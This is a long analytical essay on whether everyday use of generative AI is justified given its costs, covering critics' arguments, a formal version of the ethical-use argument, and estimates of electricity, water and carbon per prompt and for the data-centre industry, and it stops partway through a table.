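# Can the Convenience of Generative AI Justify Its Environmental and Social Costs?

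## The argument that convenience does not justify the costs

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, video, sound or code on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products. A company first builds the underlying program, called a model, by running an enormous collection of text or pictures through thousands of specialised chips. This stage is called training. Chips also have to compute the finished model's answer to each request, which is called inference. Most of this computing happens in data centres, buildings full of computers that draw electricity day and night and often use water for cooling.

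Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many people have concluded that nobody should use such products for everyday purposes. Most of them grant that the software saves time or amuses people, but they think it damages the climate, harms workers, artists and government, and possibly endangers humanity's survival. Their view, the ethical-use argument, is that using generative AI for convenience or entertainment is wrong because its environmental and social harms outweigh those benefits. Someone can accept this argument and still support using AI in cancer research.

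### What the critics say

In *Why I'm against the use of generative AI altogether* (2026), the novelist Andrea Bartz gives 21 reasons for her position. She concedes that "in a vacuum" the technology has helpful functions, but she objects to companies that, in her view, put profit ahead of human welfare and the environment, and to people enriching them. She considers this "not worth the convenience, time savings, companionship, education, etc." Only one of her reasons is about the environment, while seven concern the companies' conduct and six fall under the heading of humans losing control of the systems. Rebutting the worry about water would therefore answer very little of her case. *The case against generative AI* (Lyman, 2026) offers more than fifty reasons.

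Tim Bray, a veteran software developer, makes a bigger concession in *Can AI Be Made Ethical?* (2026). He thinks dismissing the output as slop was reasonable in 2025 but is now a mistake, because the tools write good, well-tested code faster than he can. He still declines to use them because he believes that the companies built their models on stolen creative and scientific work, that the energy they consume sets back the fight against climate change, and that their owners mean to replace hundreds of millions of knowledge workers. As a result, he expects to lose days to writing a dull, complicated set of tests, and he admits he'd like a computer to write them.

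Unlike most of the other critics, Bray also says what might change his mind. A royalty scheme like the one that pays musicians for radio play could resolve the complaint about theft, if a model can list the sources behind an answer. The energy use might be acceptable if AI never spreads far beyond coding and mathematics. He can only hope that a political turn against billionaires will address the damage to workers.

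*On the acceptance of GenAI* (2026), by Joep Schuurkes, who writes about software testing, uses eight sentences beginning "I accept" to list what a person accepts by using generative AI. The list includes stolen training data, exploited workers, the environmental harm from data centres, and more power for big technology companies and the United States. It doesn't mention any benefits or weigh them against these harms. Schuurkes treats using generative AI as accepting what went into it, though he sympathises with people whose circumstances force them to use it.

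Student newspapers published the plainest versions of this argument in 2025. Anaya Baxter wrote in The Cougar's *AI is not worth the environmental destruction it causes* (2025) that AI isn't necessary, and that people who find petitions and donations too much trouble could at least stop using it. A columnist in The Appalachian complained that people pump scarce fresh water through machines to avoid writing 250-word discussion posts. The columnist wanted casual access to end but accepted AI for clinical research and for speech-to-text tools for people with disabilities. The Plainsman's *Environmental impact of generative AI* (2025) made no such exceptions and saw "zero legitimate reasons" to use ChatGPT.

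In *No Ethical AI in 2025*, Casey Watts (2025) argues that people who object to Wal-Mart have an excuse for shopping there if it is the only shop in town for essentials. Watts thinks users of generative AI have no such excuse, since nobody has to use it. Like Bray, Watts would reconsider if the facts changed, and might accept a model with properly sourced data, a small environmental footprint and much less bias.

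### How many people refuse for these reasons

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, surveyed scientists who write programs for their research and counted those who refuse to use generative AI for it. They collected usable answers from 868 scientists between 10 July and 25 August 2025. They recruited through mailing lists and online communities, so the sample is not random, and 843 of the respondents worked in the United States. They asked anyone who had never tried generative AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, to explain why in an open question.

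The question drew 210 written answers, and one answer could count under several themes. Ethical concerns appeared in 45 answers (21.4%), and the same number mentioned wanting to build or keep one's own programming skills. Slightly fewer said that the respondent had no need for the tools (42), that the tools saved no time (41) or that they were inaccurate (40). Of the answers that raised ethical concerns, 25 mentioned the environment and 24 mentioned the practices of AI companies. One respondent came close to stating the ethical-use argument, writing that the environmental and social impact "isn't worth the small amount of time they would save me".

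Environmental objections appear in about 12% of the non-users' answers and come from about 3% of the whole sample. These figures could understate the worry, because the researchers offered no list of reasons to tick and did not put this question to people who use the tools but feel guilty about it. They could also overstate it, because the survey was about programming, and a scientist who won't use ChatGPT for data analysis may still ask it for recipes.

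Among the general public, many non-users have simpler reasons. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 151 of 373 non-users did not know that chatbots existed or could not operate them. The other 222 preferred not to use them or saw no use for them, and "preference" could cover either moral refusal or indifference. People can also cut back without quitting, as a primary school teacher in *Relief or displacement?* (2025) reported doing after seeing something about AI's water use.

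### The argument in premises

The computer scientist William Bowman, who sympathises with the critics' conclusion, complains in *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026) that their arguments are hard to judge in the form people usually give them. Set out in steps, the ethical-use argument looks like this:

1. Generative AI causes serious environmental, social and political harm, and adds to the risk of a catastrophe.
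2. What users get from it is mostly convenience and entertainment.
3. A person who uses it shares responsibility for the harm.
4. Benefits of that kind cannot justify harm of that kind.

Therefore using generative AI for convenience or entertainment is wrong.

**Harm.** Premise 1 is mostly a matter of measurement. A harm is the difference between the world as it is and the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise, and a total for all data centres doesn't measure that difference. Baxter cites the 3–4% of American energy that data centres consume and describes the electricity as training AI models. Bray relies on a similar figure, four or five percent of the country's electricity. But data centres also carry email, films and bank records. The scientist whom Bray quotes for that figure put the earlier level at one to two percent, so the rise is between two and four percentage points,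 and generative AI accounts for some of that rise.

Much of the harm is also an externality, a cost that the product's price leaves out and that falls on people who neither make nor buy it. Watts points to households around Baltimore, whose electricity bills have risen partly because of new data centres. These households pay more whether or not they use AI, and chatbot subscribers' fees do not compensate them.

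Evidence of catastrophic risk can't come from counting past AI catastrophes. Bartz instead cites the chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, who has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at one in four. Other severe critics of the industry reject such estimates. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, object strongly to the fossil-fuelled building of data centres, yet regard the talk of existential danger as inflated and as good marketing, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. They and Bartz can't both be right about this part of premise 1, but the argument doesn't need them to agree. One harm would be enough if it were too grave by itself for convenience to justify.

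"Harm to the state" has two meanings that need separate evidence, since a state could gain tax revenue from a data centre while its democracy got worse. Some critics mean the region that hosts the data centres. Hannah Wright, for example, calls AI "a waste of precious water in our warm state" in the student column *AI is not your friend*. Her complaint could be checked against water records, power tariffs and local tax receipts. Others mean government and democracy. Eugen Rochko, who built the social network Mastodon and led it until 2025, argues in *Objections to "AI"* that language models move income from most people to a few billionaires, and that economic power turns into political power. Bartz points to a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president to Donald Trump's political fund. Evidence of political harm would have to come from campaign finance records and from what legislatures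 did afterwards.

**Convenience.** Records of what people ask for and experiments on how much time they save are relevant to premise 2. A columnist in The Collegian cites OpenAI's finding that 73% of conversations have nothing to do with work, alongside examples such as what to pack for a holiday. That figure is weak evidence for the premise, because questions outside work can be serious, such as one about a rash or a tenancy agreement, and plenty of paid work is trivial. The critics themselves describe a wider range of benefits than the premise does. Bartz lists education and companionship, and the task Bray would like to hand over is skilled work.

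Bartz and Watts oppose using the present products for anything, which is a stronger conclusion than premise 2 can support. To reach it, they must hold that even education or a disabled person's independence does not justify the harm. That is much harder to defend than the same claim about packing for a holiday.

**Responsibility.** Even if generative AI does as much harm as its critics believe, it takes a further argument to show that someone who uses it shares responsibility. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025), the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht distinguishes two such arguments. The first, difference-making, holds that the act changes how much harm occurs or how likely it is. This may be false. De Fine Licht points out that companies build general-purpose models for everybody, so one university that keeps its students from using them may not prevent any training.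 The second, complicity, holds that the user wrongfully participates in a harm that others cause, whether or not the user's own part changes the outcome. Schuurkes's "I accept" is a claim of this kind, so measuring electricity use could not refute it. One can test it by asking whether the same principle would also condemn most of what a person buys, and whether one would accept that conclusion.

The columnist in The Appalachian wrote that using ChatGPT enriches Elon Musk because he was an early investor. Musk put money into OpenAI when it was a nonprofit and now runs a competitor, so he is a poor example to support a claim that ChatGPT users are complicit.

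The harm attributed to one user also depends on the method of attribution. Marginal attribution counts only what their use adds to the total, so it leaves out the training of an existing model, which the company has already done whether or not the user sends a request. Average attribution gives each user an equal share of the total, so it spreads the training over every request. Matt May (2026), in *On artificial intelligence*, goes further and holds that users accept a share of all the training that led up to a model, along with the infrastructure being built for its successors. Anyone who adopts May's rule needs to avoid counting the same training run twice, once for users of the old model and again for users of the new one.

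For electricity, the choice of method matters less than one might expect. Bray had hoped that companies could share the burden of training, and was shocked to find estimates that inference takes 80–90% of the energy. If those are right, a request that needs one watt-hour of inference (what a 10-watt lamp uses in six minutes) needs between 1.11 and 1.25 watt-hours with its share of training included. That adds at most a quarter, which is too little to make trivial energy use serious. The two methods differ much more for the things that revenue and growing demand bring about, such as the next data centre or lobbying campaign. An equal share of these is easy to calculate, but the difference one customer makes might be nothing, or a small chance of something large.

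*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) describes an "inaction triangle", in which citizens blame companies for lacking climate ambition and companies reply that they only serve their customers. Each group can use the other as an excuse to do nothing, but that does not make either excuse a good one.

**Weighing.** Premise 4 is a moral claim, and its phrase "harm of that kind" makes it easy to compare one person's benefit with the harm from everyone's use. Suppose a product gives each of a million people $10 worth of convenience a year and does $5 million of damage. The convenience is worth $10 million in total, twice the damage, and each user's equal share of the damage is $5. The product looks unjustified only if one user's $10 is compared with the full $5 million. If the damage were $20 million, each user's share would be $20, and the critics would be right by the same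 arithmetic. Much of the popular case compares the total harm with the benefit of a single email, which doesn't show whether the convenience justifies the harm.

A critic can reply that it is a mistake to add up benefits and harms across different people. The problem of aggregation is whether many small benefits to different people can outweigh a large harm to a few, and it is reasonable to doubt that any number of shortened emails makes up for one traumatised worker or one death. The usual test is to compare cases, and anyone who rejects all such adding up has to account for ordinary traffic, which kills people partly for the sake of other people's convenience.

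One popular reply to the critics, that generative AI is here to stay and so people may as well learn to use it, addresses none of the four premises. The Times Higher Education essay *AI is here to stay, so we may as well learn to use it? That's a cop-out* compares this to eating meat. People will go on eating meat, but that would be a strange reason to discuss only how to eat it responsibly and never whether to eat it.

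### A prompt, a subscription, a policy and an industry

Luccioni and LaCroix complain that people who criticise "AI" switch between models, applications, infrastructure and imagined future systems without saying so. Critics also switch between judging a single prompt, a monthly subscription, an institution's policy, and the industry as a whole, including everything it builds and lobbies for. *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use* (Innes, 2026) describes two camps of well-informed commentators, one urging people to be mindful of their use and the other telling them that it is negligible. The camps look less opposed once we consider what each is judging, because a single prompt can have a negligible impact even if the industry does great damage.

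A student might use ChatGPT, for which her university pays a flat yearly fee, to shorten a cover letter. Her request uses a little electricity and brings in no extra revenue, and she may fairly think that saving ten minutes justifies it. If she paid $20 a month herself, the electricity would be the same, but $240 a year would go to a company whose lobbying she opposes. She might then decide that she ought to cancel if a free tool would do nearly as well. A university covering 40,000 people would spend $960,000 a year even at a tenth of her price, and a customer that large can demand energy figures before it renews. It might do wrong by signing without asking for them, although none of its students does wrong by prompting. The student can also keep using ChatGPT while believing that the industry should stop building gas-fired data centres, and vote accordingly.

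Some people do divide their verdicts this way. In Ahuja's *The AI Conversation We're All Having* (2026), Allison Agsten, who directs a climate journalism centre at the University of Southern California, describes students wondering about the environmental impact of the university's ChatGPT licence. Agsten knows about the damage but uses AI every day and finds that it greatly speeds up research. *I work on AI and use it often* (Bangor Daily News, 2026) opposes big data centres. *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (Cecile, 2026) agrees with the critics that AI risks terrible harm but denies that a boycott can get rid of it. An opponent could rightly call any of this hypocrisy only if a bad industry made every use of its products wrong, which premise 3 has to establish.

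A particular use of generative AI can also be wrong when the company's practices are acceptable. Lyman's list includes nonconsensual pornography, and a prompt that produces such a picture of a classmate is wrong even if the data centre runs on solar power and the company has paid every artist whose work it used.

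## The energy, carbon and water behind a single use

When a student asks ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter, computers in a data centre work for a few seconds. Published estimates of the electricity this takes differ by a factor of about 100. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of these estimates, lists 33 figures for one short chatbot answer, ranging from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt lamp uses the lowest amount in about 12 seconds and the highest in about 20 minutes.

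Neither number has to be a mistake. They describe different models, and researchers also disagree about which machines to count.

### Which machines to count

The specialised chips that run the model use most of the electricity, but the ordinary processors and memory in their servers draw power too. A company also keeps spare servers switched on for busy moments. The building needs cooling, and its power equipment loses some electricity as heat. Making the chips also took energy. A researcher who measures only the chips' power will therefore publish a lower figure for the same answer than one who counts the whole building.

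In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Google measured that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, other processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. When they counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the figure fell to 0.10 Wh. Google called that lower figure "an optimistic scenario at best" when it announced the study.

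Bahi uses Google's breakdown to make other people's figures comparable. If a figure covers only the chips, he multiplies it by 1.72, which is roughly the ratio of 0.24 to 0.14. If it covers the whole server but not the cooling, he multiplies it by 1.13. He leaves out idle machines and manufacture because hardly anyone reports them. The correction is rough, and it raises Google's own 0.10 Wh to 0.17 Wh, not 0.24 Wh, because no multiplier can correct for choosing the most efficient data centres.

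The hundredfold spread remains even after these corrections, so the choice of machines can't fully explain it. The lowest estimate is for a small, freely downloadable model, and the highest is a 2023 calculation that relied on early guesses about ChatGPT's hardware. When Bahi keeps only the estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large commercial service, the remaining five range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh.

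Laboratory tests also tend to overstate the energy because they often run one request at a time, while a commercial server spreads its power over many simultaneous requests. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same server needed 3.2 times less energy per token (a word or part of a word) when 16 requests arrived each second than when one did. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo and colleagues, 2026) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query under realistic assumptions about such sharing. Oviedo and colleagues think that well-known estimates made without those assumptions are 4 to 20 times too high.

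Bahi estimates that a short answer uses 0.34 Wh, with a range from 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. This is probably about right for an ordinary question to a big chatbot.

### The weaknesses of company figures

Google's "median prompt" figure is unusual because it is one model's average energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues measured the power going into the machines that run Gemini, added up the energy each model used over a day or longer, and divided it by the number of prompts. They then ranked the models by this average and published the figure for the model that answered the middle prompt.

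The median can be far below the average for all prompts. Suppose a light model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each and a heavy model answers the other 40% at 5 Wh each. Google's method would give a median of 0.2 Wh, while the average is 2.12 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. That makes the median a reasonable figure for someone with an ordinary question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate Google's total. In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi complains that a paper with "scale" in its title describes a single text query. The Decoder points out that the figure also leaves out heavier jobs such as image and video generation. The figure doesn't include training either.

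The carbon figure favours Google more than the energy figure does. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt. The grids that supply Google's data centres emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, but Google subtracts 251 grams for the clean electricity it contracts to buy and uses the remaining 94. Without the subtraction, the figure is about 0.09 grams per prompt. Google deserves some credit if its contracts cause new wind and solar farms to be built, but the higher figure is a better estimate of what the power stations near the data centre emitted.

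These figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues say the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. That implies the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than double the highest estimate in Bahi's list. Most of the fall came from changes to the models, including the use of smaller ones.

Unlike Google, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, didn't explain his method when he wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. WIRED (2025) noted that he didn't define an average query or say whether the number includes training. Bahi's reference value for a short answer happens to be the same 0.34 Wh, but Google's measurement and three independent calculations are close enough to it that the estimate depends little on Altman's claim.

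In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) blame the companies' secrecy for much of the confusion, because people who want a number end up repeating rough estimates without their caveats. Sasha Luccioni told MIT Technology Review that she was "really happy" about Google's data release (*In a first, Google has released data*).

### Reasoning, video and agents

Few of the heavier uses have had anything like Google's study. Bahi's reference values for them are much larger and much less certain.

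| One use | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Compared with a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| Image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 times |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 times |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 times |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 times |

A reasoning model writes out pages of working, mostly hidden from the user, before it answers. Luo and colleagues tested a model on the same mathematics problems with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, it wrote 75% more on hard competition problems and 21% more on easier ones, and its energy use rose accordingly. The 4.7 Wh figure in the table is less certain than it looks, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study.

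The video figure is less reliable. It is the median of three estimates for freely available models, whereas the median of all nine video estimates in the database is only 29 Wh. No company has published a measurement for a leading commercial video generator.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading files. The 150 Wh figure comes from Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, who analysed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, he reports that his 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were stored text from earlier steps that the agent reread, and only 0.4% were text the model wrote.

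Hausfather knows the exact number of tokens but has to estimate the energy each one took, because Anthropic doesn't publish it. The biggest unknown is the energy used for rereading. Anthropic charges a tenth as much for rereading as for new text, so Hausfather assumes it takes a tenth of the energy, and he also tries 1% and 25%. He estimates that the eight weeks took 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh for the total.

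He is also an unusually heavy user. His median session, which can contain several prompts, used about 600 Wh, while another analyst, Simon Couch, estimated his own median at 41 Wh. Asking an agent to fix one small bug should use far less than 150 Wh.

Luo and colleagues measured the energy an agent used on 50 software-repair tasks, running on a server with two chips. Each task used about 830 Wh (2,989 kilojoules). Measuring only the chips would have missed 44% of that energy. The server handled one task at a time and kept drawing power while the agent ran tests. A commercial service could use that time to process other customers' requests, so 830 Wh is probably too high for one running the same model. However, the leading commercial agents run on larger models than the one tested.

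A formula derived by Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, gives a rough check on Hausfather's range. They calculate that a single request from an agent uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, or 4.8 times as much if the system stores text it has already processed. Each of Hausfather's prompts led to about a dozen requests, which would use about 20 Wh in total at 4.8 times the 0.34 Wh of an ordinary request. But his requests averaged some 230,000 tokens, against a median of 68,000 in the agent workloads the paper describes, so the true figure should be several times higher, near the bottom of his range.

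Agents also use energy on failed attempts. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran 11,621 small tasks and counted the energy of every failed attempt toward its task's total. In one example, an agent failed twice before succeeding, so the answer took about three times the energy of the successful attempt alone. Agents used more energy per correct answer than a single plain request to the same model in 41 of 45 comparisons. The four exceptions all involved one kind of calculation, which the agent passed to a calculator and the plain request usually got wrong. Using an agent for something a chatbot can already answer therefore mostly wastes electricity.

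### Water

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their machines, but most of the water used for a chatbot answer evaporates at the power stations that supply the electricity. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, covers only the data centre. Elsworth and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the machines' energy use by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average for Google's sites. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports that Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer who studies AI's water use, accused Google of "hiding the critical information".

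In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, cites an American average of 4.35 litres of water used by power stations per kilowatt-hour. That adds about 1 millilitre to the figure for Google's prompt, for a total of 1.3. Masley suspects the average is too high, partly because it includes evaporation from the lakes behind hydroelectric dams. He still allows 2 millilitres per prompt to be safe, but wrongly attributes that figure to Google's study, which gives only the water used on site.

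Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computers' energy use for decades, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks data centres' water footprints should leave out the water used by power stations, because people don't count that water for other industries. Whether to include it depends on the comparison. A hamburger's water footprint includes the water that grew the cattle feed, so a fair comparison has to include the power station's water. Someone worried about a town's wells should count the water the data centre takes from them, not the water used by a power station 200 miles away.

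Older estimates were much higher. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, including Ren, estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for an answer of about 300 words, based on a full life-cycle analysis of its model. The popular claim that one AI-written email uses a whole half-litre bottle is at least ten times the Riverside estimate.

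Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, found a worse error in Karen Hao's bestselling book. Hao claimed that a data centre Google planned near Santiago, Chile, could use over a thousand times as much water as the 88,000 people of Cerrillos. She had divided the data centre's 5.3 billion litres a year by the town's 5.1 million, but the town's figure was evidently in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres, so the correct ratio is about one. Masley also noted that 5.3 billion litres was the most the permit allowed, and that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used only a fifth of its allowance.

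The book also said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the study Hao cited, that range was for water withdrawn, most of which power stations return to the river. The study estimated that about a tenth of that amount evaporates. Hao thanked Masley publicly and revised the book in December 2025.

The corrected number for Chile is still large. As Molly Taft wrote in WIRED, a proposal for a single building to use as much water as a town, during a drought that has lasted nearly 15 years, is a serious matter. A court ordered Google to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, and the company dropped the project. The figure of five drops of water per answer doesn't help a resident of Cerrillos judge whether to allow the data centre.

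### Three users over a year

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the worldwide harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency published a central value of $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020. The estimate depends greatly on how much the calculation discounts harm in later decades. The agency used a rate of 2% a year for its central value, and got $120 with a rate of 2.5% and $340 with 1.5%.

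The figure no longer guides American policy. In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the interagency group that set official values and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping the measure from its decisions. He criticised the science in his order but offered no better estimate, so $190 remains a reasonable starting point for estimating the harm.

The table below covers a person who asks for 30 short answers every day, one who makes a short video every day, and one who gives a coding agent 20 tasks on each of 230 working days. It uses Bahi's reference values and assumes 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a little above the American average, which Hausfather puts at 0.341.

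| User | Electricity per year | Carbon dioxide | Climate cost at $190 a tonne | Lowest and highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 short answers a day | 3.7 kWh | 1.5 kg | $0.28 | $0.02–$1.84 |
| One short video a day | 45 kWh | 18 kg | $3.40 | $0.02–$59 |
| 20 agent tasks per working day | 690 kWh | 276 kg | $52 | $3–$227 |

The last column varies energy use, carbon intensity and the cost per tonne together. The low figures use the bottom of Bahi's energy range, Google's 0.094 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and $120 a tonne. The high figures use the top of his range, 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour and $340 a tonne. Masley cites a finding that data centres' electricity is 48% more carbon-intensive than average, which would bring the American figure to about 0.5 kilograms.

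The table's highest estimate for the chat user is less than $2 a year. The table leaves out idle machines, chip manufacturing and training (which adds at most another quarter, by the estimates Bray found), but including them doesn't change much. Masley's figure of 0.28 grams per prompt, which is meant to include everything, brings this user to about 3 kilograms and 58 cents a year. Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025) gives five grams per query, which would raise those totals to 55 kilograms and about $10.

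The agent user, by contrast, uses 690 kWh a year, a bit less than the 770 kWh Hausfather gives for an electric clothes dryer. The resulting emissions are about 6% of those from a typical American petrol car. At $1,000 a tonne, their climate cost would be $276 a year, compared with $1.50 for the chat user. At $190 a tonne, each agent task does about one cent of climate damage, which is worth it if the task saves a programmer an hour but not if nobody wanted the result.

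The chat user accounts for about 4 litres of water a year at data centres, using Google's average, and another 16 at power stations. The agent user's total is roughly 3,800 litres, about as much as it takes to make two and a half hamburgers at WIRED's figure of 400 gallons each.

### Driving, meat and streaming

Masley wrote his essay for people who feel guilty about using chatbots. He calculates that a prompt emits as much carbon dioxide as driving a car four feet or using a laptop for a minute, and about 1/150,000 of what the average American emits in a day. He says being vegan for a year saves as much as not sending a million prompts, and skipping a flight to Europe saves as much as not sending ten million. Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, went through the numbers herself in 2025 and wrote that she had "stopped worrying about it", in a passage quoted by Willison (2025)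 in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*

These comparisons hold for ordinary chat, even if the estimates are off by a factor of ten, but they don't apply to agents. A million prompts at Masley's 0.28 grams each come to 280 kilograms, almost exactly what the agent user in the table emits in a year. By Masley's figures, a vegan who started using coding agents at that rate would cancel the climate benefit of the diet. Masley recognizes that agents are different, and according to Hausfather, Masley's calculator put one moderately long agent session at about 459 Wh in June 2026.

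Masley also argues that chatting can lower a person's emissions, because someone who spends an hour reading a chatbot's answers isn't driving, playing a video game or watching Netflix, all of which use more energy per hour. This depends on what the person would otherwise be doing, but it's plausible for chat, where people can only read so fast. He makes the same point about "deep research" reports, which he guesses use 30 Wh each, since reading 14 of them would fill a working day. But people don't read everything an agent processes, so their reading speed doesn't limit its energy use in the same way. Hausfather's agents could run in parallel while he did something else, and on his heaviest day they used 11 kWh, more than a third of what an average American home uses in a day. A 150 Wh task would have to save three hours of work on a 50-watt laptop to offset its own electricity use.

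Luccioni left the AI company Hugging Face to found the Sustainable AI Group with Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce (Goldman, 2026, *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*). In WIRED's *What It Will Take to Make AI Sustainable*, she accepts part of Masley's case, granting that each query may be "not a big deal", but says this must be multiplied by the number of people using these tools. She wants companies to choose smaller models for simple jobs and to pay a little more for data centres that run on renewable power, but she doesn't conclude that people should stop using AI. Ivana Drobnjak, a computer scientist at University College London, tells Knowable Magazine that individual choices "are not meaningless".

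Masley replies that if we multiply chatbot emissions by the number of users, we should also multiply the emissions from everything else people do. If chatbots account for 1/100,000 of each person's emissions, they will account for about 1/100,000 of everyone's, and it makes sense to start with the bigger sources. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle the moral question of whether a tiny contribution can be wrong.

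Going by Bahi's figures, Masley seems right about chat and Luccioni about agents. A billion short answers a day need only about 14 megawatts of continuous power. If a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks and asked for 20 short answers a day, their use would draw 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as the research firm Gartner expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2026. Far fewer than a billion people currently use agents that way.

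Masley and Luccioni both want more disclosure. Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, supports holding AI companies to account for their energy use, and Luccioni would like ChatGPT and Claude to show a small energy meter after each query. Such disclosure might also prevent mistakes like the one in Fast Company Middle East, which reported Hausfather's figure of 150 watt-hours per prompt as 150 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an average American home for about five days.

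## The environmental damage done by the industry as a whole

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That was 17% more than the year before and a little over 1.5% of the electricity used worldwide. The report's reviewers included Luccioni and Koomey, as well as people from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. In November it gave a slightly higher figure for 2030, roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

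The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total. That implies about 175 million tonnes today. At $190 a tonne, the climate damage is about $33 billion a year now and $67 billion in 2035. The 2035 figure is probably low, because estimates of the damage per tonne rise for later years.

### How much of this is AI

The IEA doesn't report a figure for AI alone, but it estimates that "AI-focused" data centres, those with large numbers of specialised AI chips, used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. It projects that they will use 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their current use, so they must have used less than 155 TWh in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, allows a second estimate because it projects that electricity use by all other data centres will grow by 40% by 2030.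 Those other data centres would use about 480 TWh in 2030, so they used about 343 TWh in 2025, which leaves about 142 TWh for AI-focused ones.

About 150 TWh, or 30% of the total, is therefore a fair estimate for AI-focused sites. It's rougher for generative AI, because the same chips are also used to select the videos and adverts people see, and some chatbots run in ordinary data centres. The IEA bases its model on server shipments because companies don't publish what computing is done in each building.

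AI accounts for a much larger share of the growth in data centres' electricity use than of the total. If AI-focused sites increased their use by half to reach 150 TWh, they added 50 of the roughly 70 TWh that all data centres added in 2025. Critics are right to blame AI for most of the increase, but blaming it for all 485 TWh that data centres used overstates its use about threefold.

Projections of data centres' electricity use are reasonably firm until 2030, because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit how fast anyone can build. The IEA's four scenarios range from 833 to 1,008 TWh for 2030 and from 942 to 1,637 TWh for 2035. Lists of planned projects are a poor guide to demand in either year. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked the grid operator for over 230 gigawatts (GW), while the state's record demand is 85 GW.

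Thirty per cent of $33 billion is about $10 billion a year in climate damage. Divided among a billion users, that is $10 each, about 35 times the 28 cents estimated earlier for someone who asks a chatbot 30 short questions a day. Either the 28-cent estimate is wrong or most of the electricity goes to something other than short chatbot questions.

### From one prompt to 485 terawatt-hours

If a billion people each use 24 watt-hours a day, together they use 24 gigawatt-hours a day. That is an average of one gigawatt, or 8.76 terawatt-hours over a year. All data centres together drew an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, and the AI-focused ones drew about 17.

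Thirty short answers at 0.34 Wh each use about 10 Wh, so answering that many a day for a billion people would take only 0.4 GW. The IEA did a similar calculation for 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches. Using a generous estimate of 1 Wh per query, it got 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. Kauf notes that the electricity data centres now use could produce more text than all the world's adults could read. At 0.34 Wh an answer, that electricity would be enough to give every adult several hundred answers a day.

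The table adds heavier uses, with Bahi's energy estimates and guesses about how many people use AI in each way. The guesses are meant to be generous for 2025.

| Use | Assumed amount | Average power (GW) | TWh per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 30 a day for a billion people | 0.4 | 3.7 |
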